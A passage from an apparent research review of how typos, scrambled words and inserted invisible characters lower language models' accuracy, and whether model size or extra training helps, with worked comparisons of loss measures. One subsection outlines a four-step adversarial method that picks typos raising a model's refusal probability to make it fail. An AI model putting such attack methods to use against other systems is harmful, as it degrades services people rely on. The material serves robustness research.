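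The tokenizer may be part of the reason. Tokenizers tend to have fewer whole-word tokens for languages that are rare in their training text. Peters and Martins found that GPT-3.5's tokenizer split a correctly spelled Korean word into about four pieces on average, and an English word into 1.2. Comparing languages therefore can't easily separate the effect of less training text from that of a less suitable tokenizer.

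Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with most models losing more in English than in other languages. On sentence pairs, mBERT lost 10.6 points in English and 3.0 in Hindi. But they had damaged 14% of the English words and only 9% of the Hindi ones, and about twice as many verbs in English as in Spanish, German or French. Verbs usually matter more to a sentence's meaning than words such as "the", so the English test was probably harder.

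Typos can still lower a model's accuracy after further training in the language. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, several of which had extra training on Japanese. Wrong and transposed letters consistently lowered accuracy on three sets of questions. Many people type Japanese in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so one slip can change a whole word. For example, typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" ("participation") produces a meaningless string. Even a Japanese reader might struggle to recover the intended word, so extra training may help little with such errors.

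### Training finished models on noisy text

Researchers can test the effect of training more directly by training a finished model further on text with typos, which leaves its size unchanged. Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) did this with five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*. They used about 64 million tokens of web text, compared with the trillions in a modern model's original training.

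They left about half of the documents clean. In the rest, they damaged a random share of the words by adding, dropping, replacing or swapping letters. The original model then read the clean version of each text while a copy of it read the noisy version. Training adjusted the copy to make the same predictions as the original. After "Timgni wfill be", for example, the copy should expect "continued" as strongly as the original does after "Timing will be". For each undamaged token, training reduced this quantity:

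loss = −Σ P(original predicts v from clean text) × log P(copy predicts v from noisy text)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Kojima and colleagues skipped the damaged words so the copy would not learn to write typos.

They then tested the models on text in which each word had about a 50% chance of being replaced by a misspelling taken from real writing. After the extra training, all five models improved by 1.0 to 4.3 points at judging film reviews and sorting news stories by topic. Misspellings in the news stories had lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 5.7 points before the extra training and lowered it by 3.1 points afterwards, while its accuracy on clean text did not fall. The gains were less consistent on two harder tests that asked for a rating on a five-point scale, and GPT-2 XL got slightly worse.

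Simply adding typos to ordinary training did not work. When Kojima and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to predict the next token of noisy text, its score on the misspelt news stories fell from 77.6% to 8.6%. But the same training on clean text also lowered the score, to 71.8%, and they blame the small batches of text in their set-up. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer includes careless writing in a model's original training.

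Training on noisy text can also make a model seem more robust than it is. When Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM to find names in noisy text, the gap between its clean and noisy scores in English shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4. Most of that change came from a 2.2-point fall in the clean score, while the noisy score rose by only 0.5. In Spanish, the noisy score rose by 2.7 points and the clean score fell by 2.0.

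These experiments show that training can change a model's tolerance of typos without any change in size. But neither study trained several sizes of one model on noisy text, so we can't conclude that training usually matters more than size.

### When larger models also read more text

Comparisons within a family are supposed to isolate the effect of size, but some developers train their larger models on more text. If reading more helps a model cope with typos, part of the apparent benefit of size comes from the text. The developers' published token counts show how serious this problem is for the three families that Zhao and colleagues tested:

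| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Relative drop, 10% typo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4 and 12 billion | 2, 4 and 12 trillion | 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7 and 13 billion | 4, 4 and 5 trillion | 9.5%, 7.9% and 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4 and 8 billion | about 36 trillion each | 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% |

The largest Gemma model was trained on six times as much text as the smallest, so its smaller loss could come from its size, the extra training text or both. Qwen3 fits the view that training matters more, because its three sizes were trained on about the same amount of text and the largest did no better than the smallest.

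Extra training text is unlikely to account for the whole benefit of size. OLMo's largest model was trained on only a quarter more text than its smallest but lost less than half as large a share of its score. Meta trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, and in *Brittlebench* the larger one lost about half as large a share of its score to typos as the smaller one. Even Qwen3 showed a clear benefit from size in the harsher mathematics tests by Zhuo and colleagues, though distillation complicates comparisons between its sizes.

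Comparisons between model families give mixed support to the idea that training on more text helps. The smallest Qwen3 model lost the same share as a Gemma model that was more than twice its size but was trained on a ninth as much text. Qwen3 8B also lost a much smaller share than Llama 3.1 8B in *Brittlebench*. But the largest Gemma and OLMo models lost less than Qwen3 8B, although they were trained on far less text. They were also about one and a half times its size, and the families differ in so many other ways that none of these comparisons can settle the question.

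Size and training text may also work together. Kojima and colleagues suggest that models learn from web text which misspellings belong to which words, and that larger models learn more of these links. If so, a small model would gain less from the same typo-filled text, and it would make little sense to attribute one share of typo tolerance to size and another to training text.

The best way to separate the effects of size and training is to train models of different sizes on identical text. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models for such experiments, training every size on the same text in the same order. Ganesh and colleagues tested three of the sizes, but none got more than 10% of the clean requests right, which is too few to usefully measure how much typos reduce accuracy. There seems to be no other published comparison of typo losses across the Pythia sizes.

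The closest substitute is the controlled experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, in which larger models did better on the group of alterations that included typos. This is evidence that size alone helps, at least up to 7 billion parameters, but they also found that the choice of tokenizer mattered more.

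## Whether the benefit of size depends on how the loss is measured

Much of the evidence that larger models tolerate typos better is based on relative drops, which are the accuracy points lost divided by accuracy on clean text. Larger models usually have higher accuracy on clean text, so their relative drops can be smaller even when they lose as many points as smaller models.

### From relative drops to points lost

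This happened in the tests by Zhao and colleagues with typos in 10% of words. Their noisy scores and relative drops are enough to work out the clean scores:

clean score = noisy score ÷ (1 − relative drop)

For the smallest Gemma 3 model, that is 21.46 ÷ 0.901 = 23.8, so typos cost it 2.4 points. The same calculation for all nine instruction-tuned models gives:

| Model | Clean score | Noisy score | Relative drop | Points lost |
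|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 23.8 | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 51.4 | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 61.4 | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 18.0 | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 31.7 | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 38.5 | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 29.5 | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 48.5 | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
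| Qwen3, 8 billion | 50.0 | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

In Gemma and OLMo, the relative drop shrinks by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, but the points lost barely change. In Qwen3, the smallest and largest models have the same relative drop, but the largest loses 1.2 points more. The results therefore suggest that size helps in two of the three families when loss is measured as a relative drop, but in none when it is measured in points.

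### The error ratio

A third measure compares the wrong answers before and after the noise:

error ratio = (100% − noisy accuracy) ÷ (100% − clean accuracy)

The error ratio is a model's error rate on noisy text divided by its error rate on clean text, so a ratio of 2 means that noise doubles the number of wrong answers. This measure can make a clear benefit of size disappear. When Zhuo and colleagues fed correctly spelled mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 one character at a time, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 13.2 percentage points of accuracy and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 5.3. But the smaller model's error rate rose from 17.2% to 30.4% and the larger one's from 6.4% to 11.7%, so both error ratios are about 1.8.

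The typo results in *Brittlebench* also depend on the measure. Qwen3 lost 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 7.5 at 32 billion, but its error ratio rose from 1.38 to 1.41. Llama 3.1's relative drop halved between 8 and 70 billion parameters, while its error ratio rose from 1.16 to 1.20.

The measures disagree most about the heavy typos that Zhuo and colleagues put in 30% of words:

| Qwen3 parameters | Points lost | Relative drop | Error ratio |
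|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 41.8 | 71% | 2.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 47.3 | 61% | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 57.8 | 64% | 7.4 |
| 8 billion | 47.3 | 51% | 8.0 |
| 14 billion | 40.7 | 43% | 8.7 |
| 32 billion | 33.8 | 35% | 9.0 |

The relative drop shrinks as models get larger, except for a small rise at 4 billion parameters. The number of points lost increases up to 4 billion parameters and then decreases. The error ratio gets worse with each increase in size.

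The error ratio is misleading here. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 62% of the problems with typos and the 8-billion one solved 46%, yet the larger model has the worse ratio because its error rate on clean text was so low, at 4.2% compared with 6.8%.

### Floors and ceilings

The smallest Qwen3 model has the lowest error ratio in the table partly because its ratio could not go much higher. It got 41% of the clean problems wrong, so even if it had failed every problem with typos, its ratio would have been only 2.4. The 32-billion-parameter model's ratio could have reached almost 24.

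Points lost are also limited, since a model can't lose more points than it started with. This floor effect is clearest when the noise is so heavy that every model fails. With typos in all eligible words, none of the six models in the table solved more than 6% of the problems. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 94 points and the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 58, but only because the larger model started higher. The relative drops, all between 94% and 99%, show more accurately that models of every size failed almost completely.

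A ceiling effect is the opposite problem, in which a test is too easy to show differences between the models. When Zhuo and colleagues cut correctly spelled words at random points, Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 93.6% to 93.2%, so a more capable model could hardly have done better. To reveal a benefit of size, a test needs noise heavy enough to hurt the larger model but light enough that the smaller one still solves a fair number of problems.

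### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score from guessing alone, about 25% with four options. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random:

corrected score = (accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

Rescaling accuracy so that random guessing (25%) scores zero lowers the smaller EXAONE model's score on the clean Korean exams that Lee and Lee used from 41.9% to 22.5%, and the larger model's from 47.2% to 29.6%. The relative drop from neighbouring-key typos then rises from 6.7% to 17% for the smaller model and from 7.4% to 16% for the larger one, so the larger model no longer seems more fragile.

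With four options, the correction for guessing makes every loss in points a third larger, so it can't change which model lost more. It leaves the error ratio unchanged, because it increases the clean and noisy error rates in the same proportion. It can change the order of the models only when loss is measured by relative drop. The relative drop changes most for weak models, because guessing accounts for a larger share of their scores.

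Guessing may also explain why Qwen3 showed no benefit from size in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. A model that guessed on the three multiple-choice tasks and scored zero on mathematics and translation would average about 17, if all five tasks counted equally. If 17 is treated as the floor and losses are measured relative to the score above it, Qwen3's drops are about 13%, 12% and 9% from smallest to largest, and Gemma's are 33%, 8% and 5%. By this measure, size seems to help Qwen3, as it did on the AIME problems. The smallest OLMo model scored 18.0 on clean text, so its score had almost no room to fall before reaching the floor.

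These corrected figures are rough, because models don't always behave as the correction assumes. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, not a quarter. A model may also fail to give a usable answer. In one *Brittlebench* test, Romanou and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a few solved examples and put quotation marks around the prompt, and it scored only 10.7%. Random guessing would have scored about twice that, so subtracting a guessing rate from this score makes no sense. The model probably often failed to give its answer in the required format.

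### Which measure suits the question of size

Noisy accuracy is enough for choosing a model, though the best model on clean text is not always the best on text with typos. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each test with and without typos, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. Points lost measure the extra risk to users. The error ratio is useful to a company whose staff correct the model's mistakes, since a ratio of 1.8 means 80% more corrections.

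None of these directly measures how much damage the noise itself does. Suppose that typos make a model misread one in ten of the questions it could otherwise answer, and never turn a wrong answer into a right one. Three models with this same weakness but different clean accuracy would have these results:

| Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Points lost | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
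| 50% | 45% | 5 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 81% | 9 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 89.1% | 9.9 | 10% | 10.9 |

Only the relative drop shows that typos affect all three models equally. The other two measures make the better models look more fragile. The relative drop is therefore the best of the three for judging whether size helps with typos in particular, though it needs a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

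The relative drop also has a weakness, because typos probably don't affect all questions equally. When a typo makes a word harder to read, a model that could barely solve the problem may fail, while one that could solve it easily may still succeed. A larger model can easily solve more of the questions on any given test, so its relative drop could be smaller even if it were no better at reading misspelt words.

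Whether this counts as tolerating typos better depends on what one wants to know. A user benefits either way. A researcher who wants to know whether larger models recover words better could give the larger model a harder test, chosen so that both models have the same accuracy on clean text. Points lost, relative drop and error ratio would then all rank the two models in the same order.

### Questions that both models can answer

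Another solution is to compare flip rates only on questions that both models answer correctly when the text is clean. Both models then start at 100% on the same questions, so differences in clean accuracy or in the mix of questions can't explain the result. This is probably the fairest simple comparison. Tsuji and colleagues also started every model at 100%, but each model had its own set of definitions.

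Lee and Lee identified 7,311 questions, out of 35,030, that all four of their main models answered correctly without typos. This set is suitable for comparing how many of those answers each model size loses when typos are added. However, they used it to test a method for deciding when a model should reason step by step, and their results on it do not show these losses.

When questions are chosen this way, the weaker model largely determines which ones qualify, so the set consists mainly of easy questions. Results on this set can't show how typos affect accuracy on the harder questions for which people might choose a larger model.

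The set also contains some of the smaller model's lucky guesses. Under the assumptions of the guessing correction, about 46% of the smaller EXAONE model's right answers on the clean exams were lucky guesses, compared with 37% for the larger one. Restricting the set to shared questions should remove many of these, but probably leaves more from the smaller model than from the larger one. If a typo makes a model guess again, the new guess will be wrong three times out of four. This would inflate the smaller model's flip rate and make size seem to help more than it does.

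Models can also change their answers without any typos, because many choose their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. If a model answers a question correctly in 80% of runs, then after a correct answer there is still a 20% chance that it will get the same text wrong on the next run. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they could not separate such changes from those caused by their alterations. They therefore treat their estimate of the variation between versions as an upper limit.

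A researcher could reduce both problems by running the clean questions several times. They could use the first few runs to select questions that both models reliably answer correctly, and another clean run to measure how often each model changes its answer without typos. Subtracting that rate from the flip rate with typos would give a better estimate of the damage typos do.

### How much of a difference could be chance

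A different set of questions would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions)

In Wang's example, two models take the same 100-question true-or-false test, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The standard error is 5 questions, so a difference of 2 is no evidence that the second model is better. The 95% interval for the first model's score runs from roughly 40% to 60%, about two standard errors either side.

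The typo studies range from very small tests to very large ones:

| Test | Questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME problems, Zhao and colleagues | 60 per language | 6.5 points |
| Commercial models, Zhu and colleagues | 100 per task | 5.0 points |
| School mathematics, Zhao and colleagues | 250 per language | 3.2 points |
| Korean exams, Lee and Lee | 35,030 | 0.3 points |

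Translating the 60 AIME problems into five languages doesn't make them equivalent to 300 separate problems, because a problem that is hard in English is usually hard in German too.

Losses are easier to measure than these figures suggest, because researchers compare clean and noisy versions of the same questions. If a question is unusually hard, it is hard in both versions, and most of that difficulty cancels out. The standard error then depends only on the questions whose results change:

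standard error of points lost = √((b + r − (b − r)²) ÷ number of questions)

Here b is the share of all questions that typos turn from right to wrong, and r is the share they turn from wrong to right.

In the earlier hypothetical, the small model lost 10 right answers out of 100 questions and gained 4, while the large one lost 10 and gained 1. The small model's net loss was 6 points, with a standard error of 3.7, so its true loss could be zero. The large model's was 9 points, with a standard error of 3.2. The difference between the two losses is 3 points, with a standard error of about 4.9 if the losses vary independently. A test of 100 questions is therefore too small to show which model loses more. About 1,000 questions would be needed to distinguish a 3-point difference from chance.

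Repeated runs can reduce the number of questions needed. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise (variation in a model's answers to the same question) usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

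The results could also vary by chance with where the typos fall. Lee and Lee generated all their typos twice more, damaging different syllables each time. Each model's average accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, and the largest change under any single kind and rate of typo was 0.57 points. The larger EXAONE model's extra loss of 2.3 points to transposed letters is therefore very unlikely to be due to which syllables they happened to damage.

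## Which kinds of noise still cause errors in large models

Suppose a shop sells apples at 20 cents each, and a customer asks a chatbot what 15 apples cost. If the customer types "aplpes", a careful reader can restore the word, and the answer is still 300 cents. If the customer types 51 instead of 15, nothing in the message shows the mistake. The correct answer to the question as typed is 1,020 cents, and a model of any size shouldn't be expected to answer 300.

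Tests of typo tolerance often mix errors that a careful reader could correct from the noisy text alone with errors that remove information needed for the correction. A larger model may be better at correcting the first kind, but it can't supply information that the text no longer contains.

| Noise | Example | Could a careful reader undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that forms no other word | "aplpes" for "apples" | Usually |
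| Misspelling that forms another word | "weak" for "week" | Usually, from the rest of the sentence |
| Misspelt name | "Marin" for "Martin" | Only if the text contains other clues |
| Changed number | 51 for 15 | Rarely |
| Scrambled word | "tskea" for "takes" | Often, with effort |
| Extra characters between all the letters | "wAoArAlAdA" for "world" | Yes, by deleting them |
| Missing capitals or punctuation | "what do 15 apples cost" | Nearly always |

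Context can change these answers. Any reader would correct "42 hours in a day" to 24. But a missing letter can turn "none of the tenants paid" into "one of the tenants paid", which makes just as much sense.

### Changed numbers

Zhu and colleagues found that typos cause errors more often when they hit numbers. They took school mathematics problems that four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had solved, and swapped adjacent characters in 10% of the words. Correct answers became wrong 77% of the time when a swap hit a numeral and 33% of the time otherwise. After they accounted for numerals, the share of damaged tokens no longer predicted which answers would change.

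This analysis covers only 237 cases, and problems with many numbers are both more likely to have one altered and probably harder. A second experiment avoids this issue by using math problems to which other researchers had added an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the part needed for the solution lowered the models' scores by 21.0 points, while doing so in an equally long irrelevant part lowered them by 2.5 points, which could be chance.

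Most typo-induced errors in models of this size probably still come from recoverable noise. For example, if swaps hit a numeral in one problem out of five, 42% of correct answers would turn wrong (0.2 × 77% + 0.8 × 33%). Problems with intact numerals would account for 26 of those 42 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the tokens of each damaged word with the original ones, and all four models returned to their accuracy on clean text. They take this to mean that typos leave the models' reasoning intact, but the result could hardly have been different, since restoring the tokens gives the model the original text again.

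In the same study, a program tried to repair the damaged text without access to the original. It replaced rare, surprising or oddly split words with common words of similar spelling. This restored about two thirds of the damaged words, but accuracy did not clearly improve for any of the four models on either of two tasks. Wrong corrections caused some of the errors, and the program could not detect changed numbers, because 51 looks as normal as 15.

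Llama 3.3 70B shows which kinds of noise still trouble a larger model. Zhu and colleagues gave it 100 yes-or-no questions about passages and 100 mathematics problems, with these results:

| Noise | Words affected | New tokens in mathematics | Passages | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 88% | 95% |
| Sound-alike words | 10% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| Neighbouring keys | 10% | 3.5% | 89% | 90% |
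| Transposed letters | 10% | 4.8% | 89% | 79% |
| Scanning errors | 10% | 6.1% | 89% | 91% |
| Scanning errors | 20% | 15.4% | 91% | 93% |

(The third column gives the new tokens that the noise introduced, as a share of the original number.)

Only transpositions did much harm, and only in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors split words into pieces the model has often seen, while transpositions produce unfamiliar pieces.

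Changed numbers are another possible explanation. If a problem contains two numbers of two or more digits, and each has a 10% chance of a swap, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, which is close to the model's 16-point loss. A neighbouring-key error can put a letter into a number, as in "1t" for 15, which at least shows that something is wrong. A scanning error such as "1O" for 10 is easy to undo. Two commercial models show a similar pattern in mathematics. GPT-4o lost 18 points to transpositions and GPT-5.4 lost 15, but each lost only 4 to neighbouring-key errors.

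If this explanation is right, much of the loss that large models still show from transpositions in mathematics comes from noise that no model could undo. The four smaller models lost 20 to 28 points to the same error, so they presumably also failed on many recoverable words. A test that transposed letters but left numbers unchanged would show whether the explanation is right.

Other researchers don't put typos in numbers, which helps explain why typos seem to do less harm in their tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that leaving numbers unchanged makes MulTypo's typos slightly less realistic. In their tests, the mathematics score of the Qwen3 family fell by a third, from about 40 to 27, with typos in 70% of words. Qwen3.5 9B also lost a third of its mathematics score in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, but with transpositions in only 10% of words. The two studies used different models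 and languages, so the treatment of numbers can't explain the whole difference, but it probably explains a good part of it.

### Typos that form another word

A typo that forms another word causes no fragmentation, and a spell-checker can't detect it by looking for unknown words. The model has to detect the error from context.

People typing Japanese enter a word's sound and then choose its characters from a list. A wrong choice produces a real word that sounds the same, such as 原罪 ("original sin") for 現在 ("currently"), both pronounced "genzai". Mibayashi and Ohshima put such errors into 384 four-choice questions and tested eleven models. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on average, compared with 4.7 points when two typed letters changed places and 6.7 when one letter replaced another. Swapping or replacing letters often turned a word into a meaningless string.

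The sound-alike errors may have done little harm partly because there were few of them. The program could replace only words on a prepared list, and many questions may have contained few such words. Mibayashi and Ohshima also point out that the rest of the question often contained enough information. For example, a question about which games console has an eight-button controller is still clear if "currently" becomes "original sin".

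Large models seem to handle sound-alike errors well in English too. Llama 3.3 70B lost at most 2 points when words were replaced with sound-alikes, while writing "weak" for "week" caused errors in 6 of the 14 models of about a billion parameters that Altıntaş and colleagues tested. This suggests that larger models do better, but the two tests are too different to prove it. In the Japanese study, no model lost more than 1.3 points to sound-alikes, so larger models had little room to do better.

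It is unclear whether larger models better tolerate the more harmful Japanese typos. Replacing a letter lowered the Sarashina models' scores by 2.1 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.2 at 1 billion and 6.0 at 3 billion. But the smallest model scored only 35% on clean questions, 10 points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. In the llm-jp family, the 13-billion-parameter model lost 8.4 points and the 7.2-billion one lost 10.1, a difference of about six questions.

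Automatic spelling correction can create errors of this kind. When Zhu and colleagues ran a spell-checker on the input to Llama 3.1 8B, it sometimes changed a word with transposed letters into the wrong dictionary word. The effect of the spell-checker ranged from 3 more correct answers per 100 to 4 fewer.

### Names and technical terms

A misspelt name can be harder to correct than an ordinary word, since "Marin" and "Martin" are both surnames and either fits the grammar of the sentence. Larger models show little sign of doing better. In the comparison of mT5 models by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, typos lowered scores for finding names by about 2 points at every size from 0.3 to 13 billion parameters.

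Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, tested much larger models on finding names in Wikipedia sentences. GPT-4o made one small change to each sentence, and people checked that the change was valid. The researchers then calculated an instability score:

instability = average of |score after the change − score before the change|

On a test with right and wrong answers, this is the share of questions that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so it can't be smaller than the number of percentage points lost.

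Misspellings gave scores of 3.0 for Claude 3.5, 3.9 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 6.6 for GPT-4o, 7.3 for GPT-5 and 11.4 for DeepSeek R1. Three far smaller and older models, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, scored between 1.4 and 4.3. But Otmakhova and colleagues had fine-tuned those three for this task, while the large models only received instructions. The misspelling could also fall outside the name, so the results are weak evidence about misspelt names.

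Noise in technical terms may cause fewer errors when a question contains other clues. Mibayashi and Ohshima imitated people who type an English word without switching off Japanese input, which turns "tanh", a mathematical function, into "たnh". Average accuracy stayed at 60.9%. But many questions may have contained few English words to damage, and the answer options remained intact.

### High typo rates

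Damaging more words removes the context that a model needs to repair each one. Whether a larger model keeps its advantage then depends on how much of each word survives. Zhuo and colleagues raised the share of damaged words in mathematics problems from 30% to 100%, leaving numbers alone. Here are the scores of two Qwen3 models:

| Words damaged | Typos, 8 billion | Typos, 32 billion | Scrambled, 8 billion | Scrambled, 32 billion |
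|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 67.0% | 83.0% |
| 50% | 27.1% | 41.4% | 53.0% | 77.1% |
| 70% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 37.1% | 70.7% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 14.0% | 62.2% |

At 30% noise, the larger model leads by 16 points with both typos and scrambled words. At 100%, its lead shrinks to 3.5 points with typos but grows to 48 points with scrambled words.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute the different effects of the two kinds of noise to how much information each preserves. Scrambling keeps every letter of a word. Their typo method makes all four errors in each damaged word, so a short word may keep too few letters for anyone to identify it. If the neighbouring words are damaged in the same way, context can't help either. Larger model size therefore helps most when the noise is severe but preserves the information.

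The effects of each type of error mostly fit this explanation. When the researchers applied the four types separately, deleting a letter did the most harm and inserting one did the least. An insertion leaves all the original letters in order, while a deletion removes one.

Milder typos also become very damaging at high rates if they can alter numbers. With transpositions in 30% of words, the four models tested by Zhu and colleagues solved an average of 11% of the mathematics problems, down from 69%. Zhu and colleagues did not test any larger model at a rate this high.

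### Typos chosen to do harm

An attacker can look for the typos that a particular model handles worst. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, did this with chat models, much as earlier researchers had done with BERT. Their program works in four steps:

1. It calculates which words of the question most affect the probability that the model will reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question."
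2. It tries out many typos in those words. Each is a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
3. It keeps the typo that makes the refusal most probable.
4. It repeats the search on the altered question until it has made the required number of edits.

Four chosen typos did far more harm than four random ones on school mathematics:

| Model | No typos | Four random typos | Four chosen typos |
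|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| Vicuna 33B | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% |

The program that chooses the typos needs access to a model's internal calculations, so Gan and colleagues tested Vicuna 33B and other large models on typos chosen to cause errors in Mistral 7B. The typos caused errors in these models too, which means that different models share some weaknesses. Nearly half of the edited words were nouns. Extra spaces were the most common edit, although they remove no information.

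Larger models did not always tolerate typos better. With eight typos chosen separately to cause errors in each model, Gemma 2B lost 70% of its mathematics score and Gemma 7B lost 42%. Gemma 7B also lost a smaller share of its score on general exam questions and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. But with eight typos chosen to cause errors in Mistral, Vicuna 33B lost 41% of its mathematics score and Vicuna 13B lost 27%, while the two lost similar shares on the other two tests. The Vicuna models come from different releases, so size may not be the cause of the difference in mathematics.

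The same eight typos lowered GPT-4's mathematics score from 88% to 81% and ChatGPT's from 72% to 58%. Gan and colleagues concluded that typos hardly matter to a model that understands text about as well as people do. Their conclusion was optimistic, because the sample had only 100 problems and the program had not chosen the typos to make GPT-4 fail. Zhu and colleagues later tested commercial models and found losses of similar size from random typos.

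*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that size alone brings little or no protection against attacks in general, although larger models benefit more from training against them.

### Scrambled words

GPT-4 could already read thoroughly scrambled text in 2023. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) asked models to restore scrambled news sentences in which only the numerals were left unchanged. The news dated from March to August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorised it. When the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, the leading models performed similarly. When all the letters were scrambled, GPT-4 still removed 95% of the differences between the scrambled sentence and the original, while the other models did much worse.

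In a second test, the models answered questions using a scrambled sentence as evidence. Cao and colleagues wanted to know how much of the sentence's value survived, so they also measured accuracy after replacing its letters with random ones:

share kept = (accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) ÷ (accuracy with clean text − accuracy with random letters)

GPT-4 kept 87.8% with every word scrambled. The answer options made the task easier. In one question, the evidence gave the winner of a golf tournament as "oJn amRh", but "Jon Rahm" was one of the four choices. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, scrambling every word lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

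Size can't be the only explanation. Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters, was among the models that fell behind, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4. Cao and colleagues suggested that the skill might come from either size or training on text with many errors.

Smaller models such as Qwen3 32B have since acquired some of this ability. Zhuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, solves 83% of mathematics problems with every word scrambled. Larger models in the Qwen3 family generally do much better than smaller ones, so the benefit of size is clearest for this kind of noise.

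### Characters inserted between letters

Zhuo and colleagues also inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. A person sees no change in the text, and a simple program could delete the additions, so the noise is completely recoverable. Yet it defeated most of the models. The scores below are for mathematics problems with up to three invisible characters after each visible one:

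| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.7% | 11.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.8% | 53.6% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |

(The last two models reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-Reasoner is DeepSeek V3.1 in its reasoning mode.)

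The added tokens must cause most of these failures. The insertions also force the tokenizer to cut every word into single letters, but the larger Qwen3 models read single letters without the added tokens almost as well as normal text. Varying the inserted characters causes more errors. Without thinking, Qwen3 30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the program always inserted the same invisible character, but only 2.2% when the program drew from all 256 available characters.

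Inserting a visible letter can lower accuracy even further. With one "A" after every character, the same model's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two. The tokenizer often merges a single "A" with a neighbouring letter into one token, which hides the original letter. When the researchers forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, accuracy no longer rose with the second "A".

Very large models do better here, but larger models don't always beat smaller ones. Qwen3 14B did worse than Qwen3 8B, and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than both. Some of the failures also reflect how the model approaches the task, since adding one solved example to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy with single insertions from 10.0% to 50.8%. Anyone running a service can delete invisible characters before passing the text to the model.

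### Noise that does almost no harm

Zhu and colleagues tested four models on prompts with filler words such as "um" and "you know" added at rates of up to 30%. The fillers had almost no effect, and no model lost as much as 5 points on any of the four tasks. The harm from typos therefore does not come from making prompts longer.

Replacing ordinary Latin letters and digits with the wide versions used in Japanese text also did not affect average accuracy in Mibayashi and Ohshima's tests. Scanning errors did little harm to Llama 3.3 70B either, although they split many words into extra pieces.

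Lower case and missing punctuation also seem harmless, though one of the studies that found this may have barely tested either. When Ganesh and colleagues converted requests to a voice assistant to lower case, accuracy did not change at all in any of the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case. Removing punctuation changed accuracy by less than 2 points in every model, but short spoken requests contain little punctuation.

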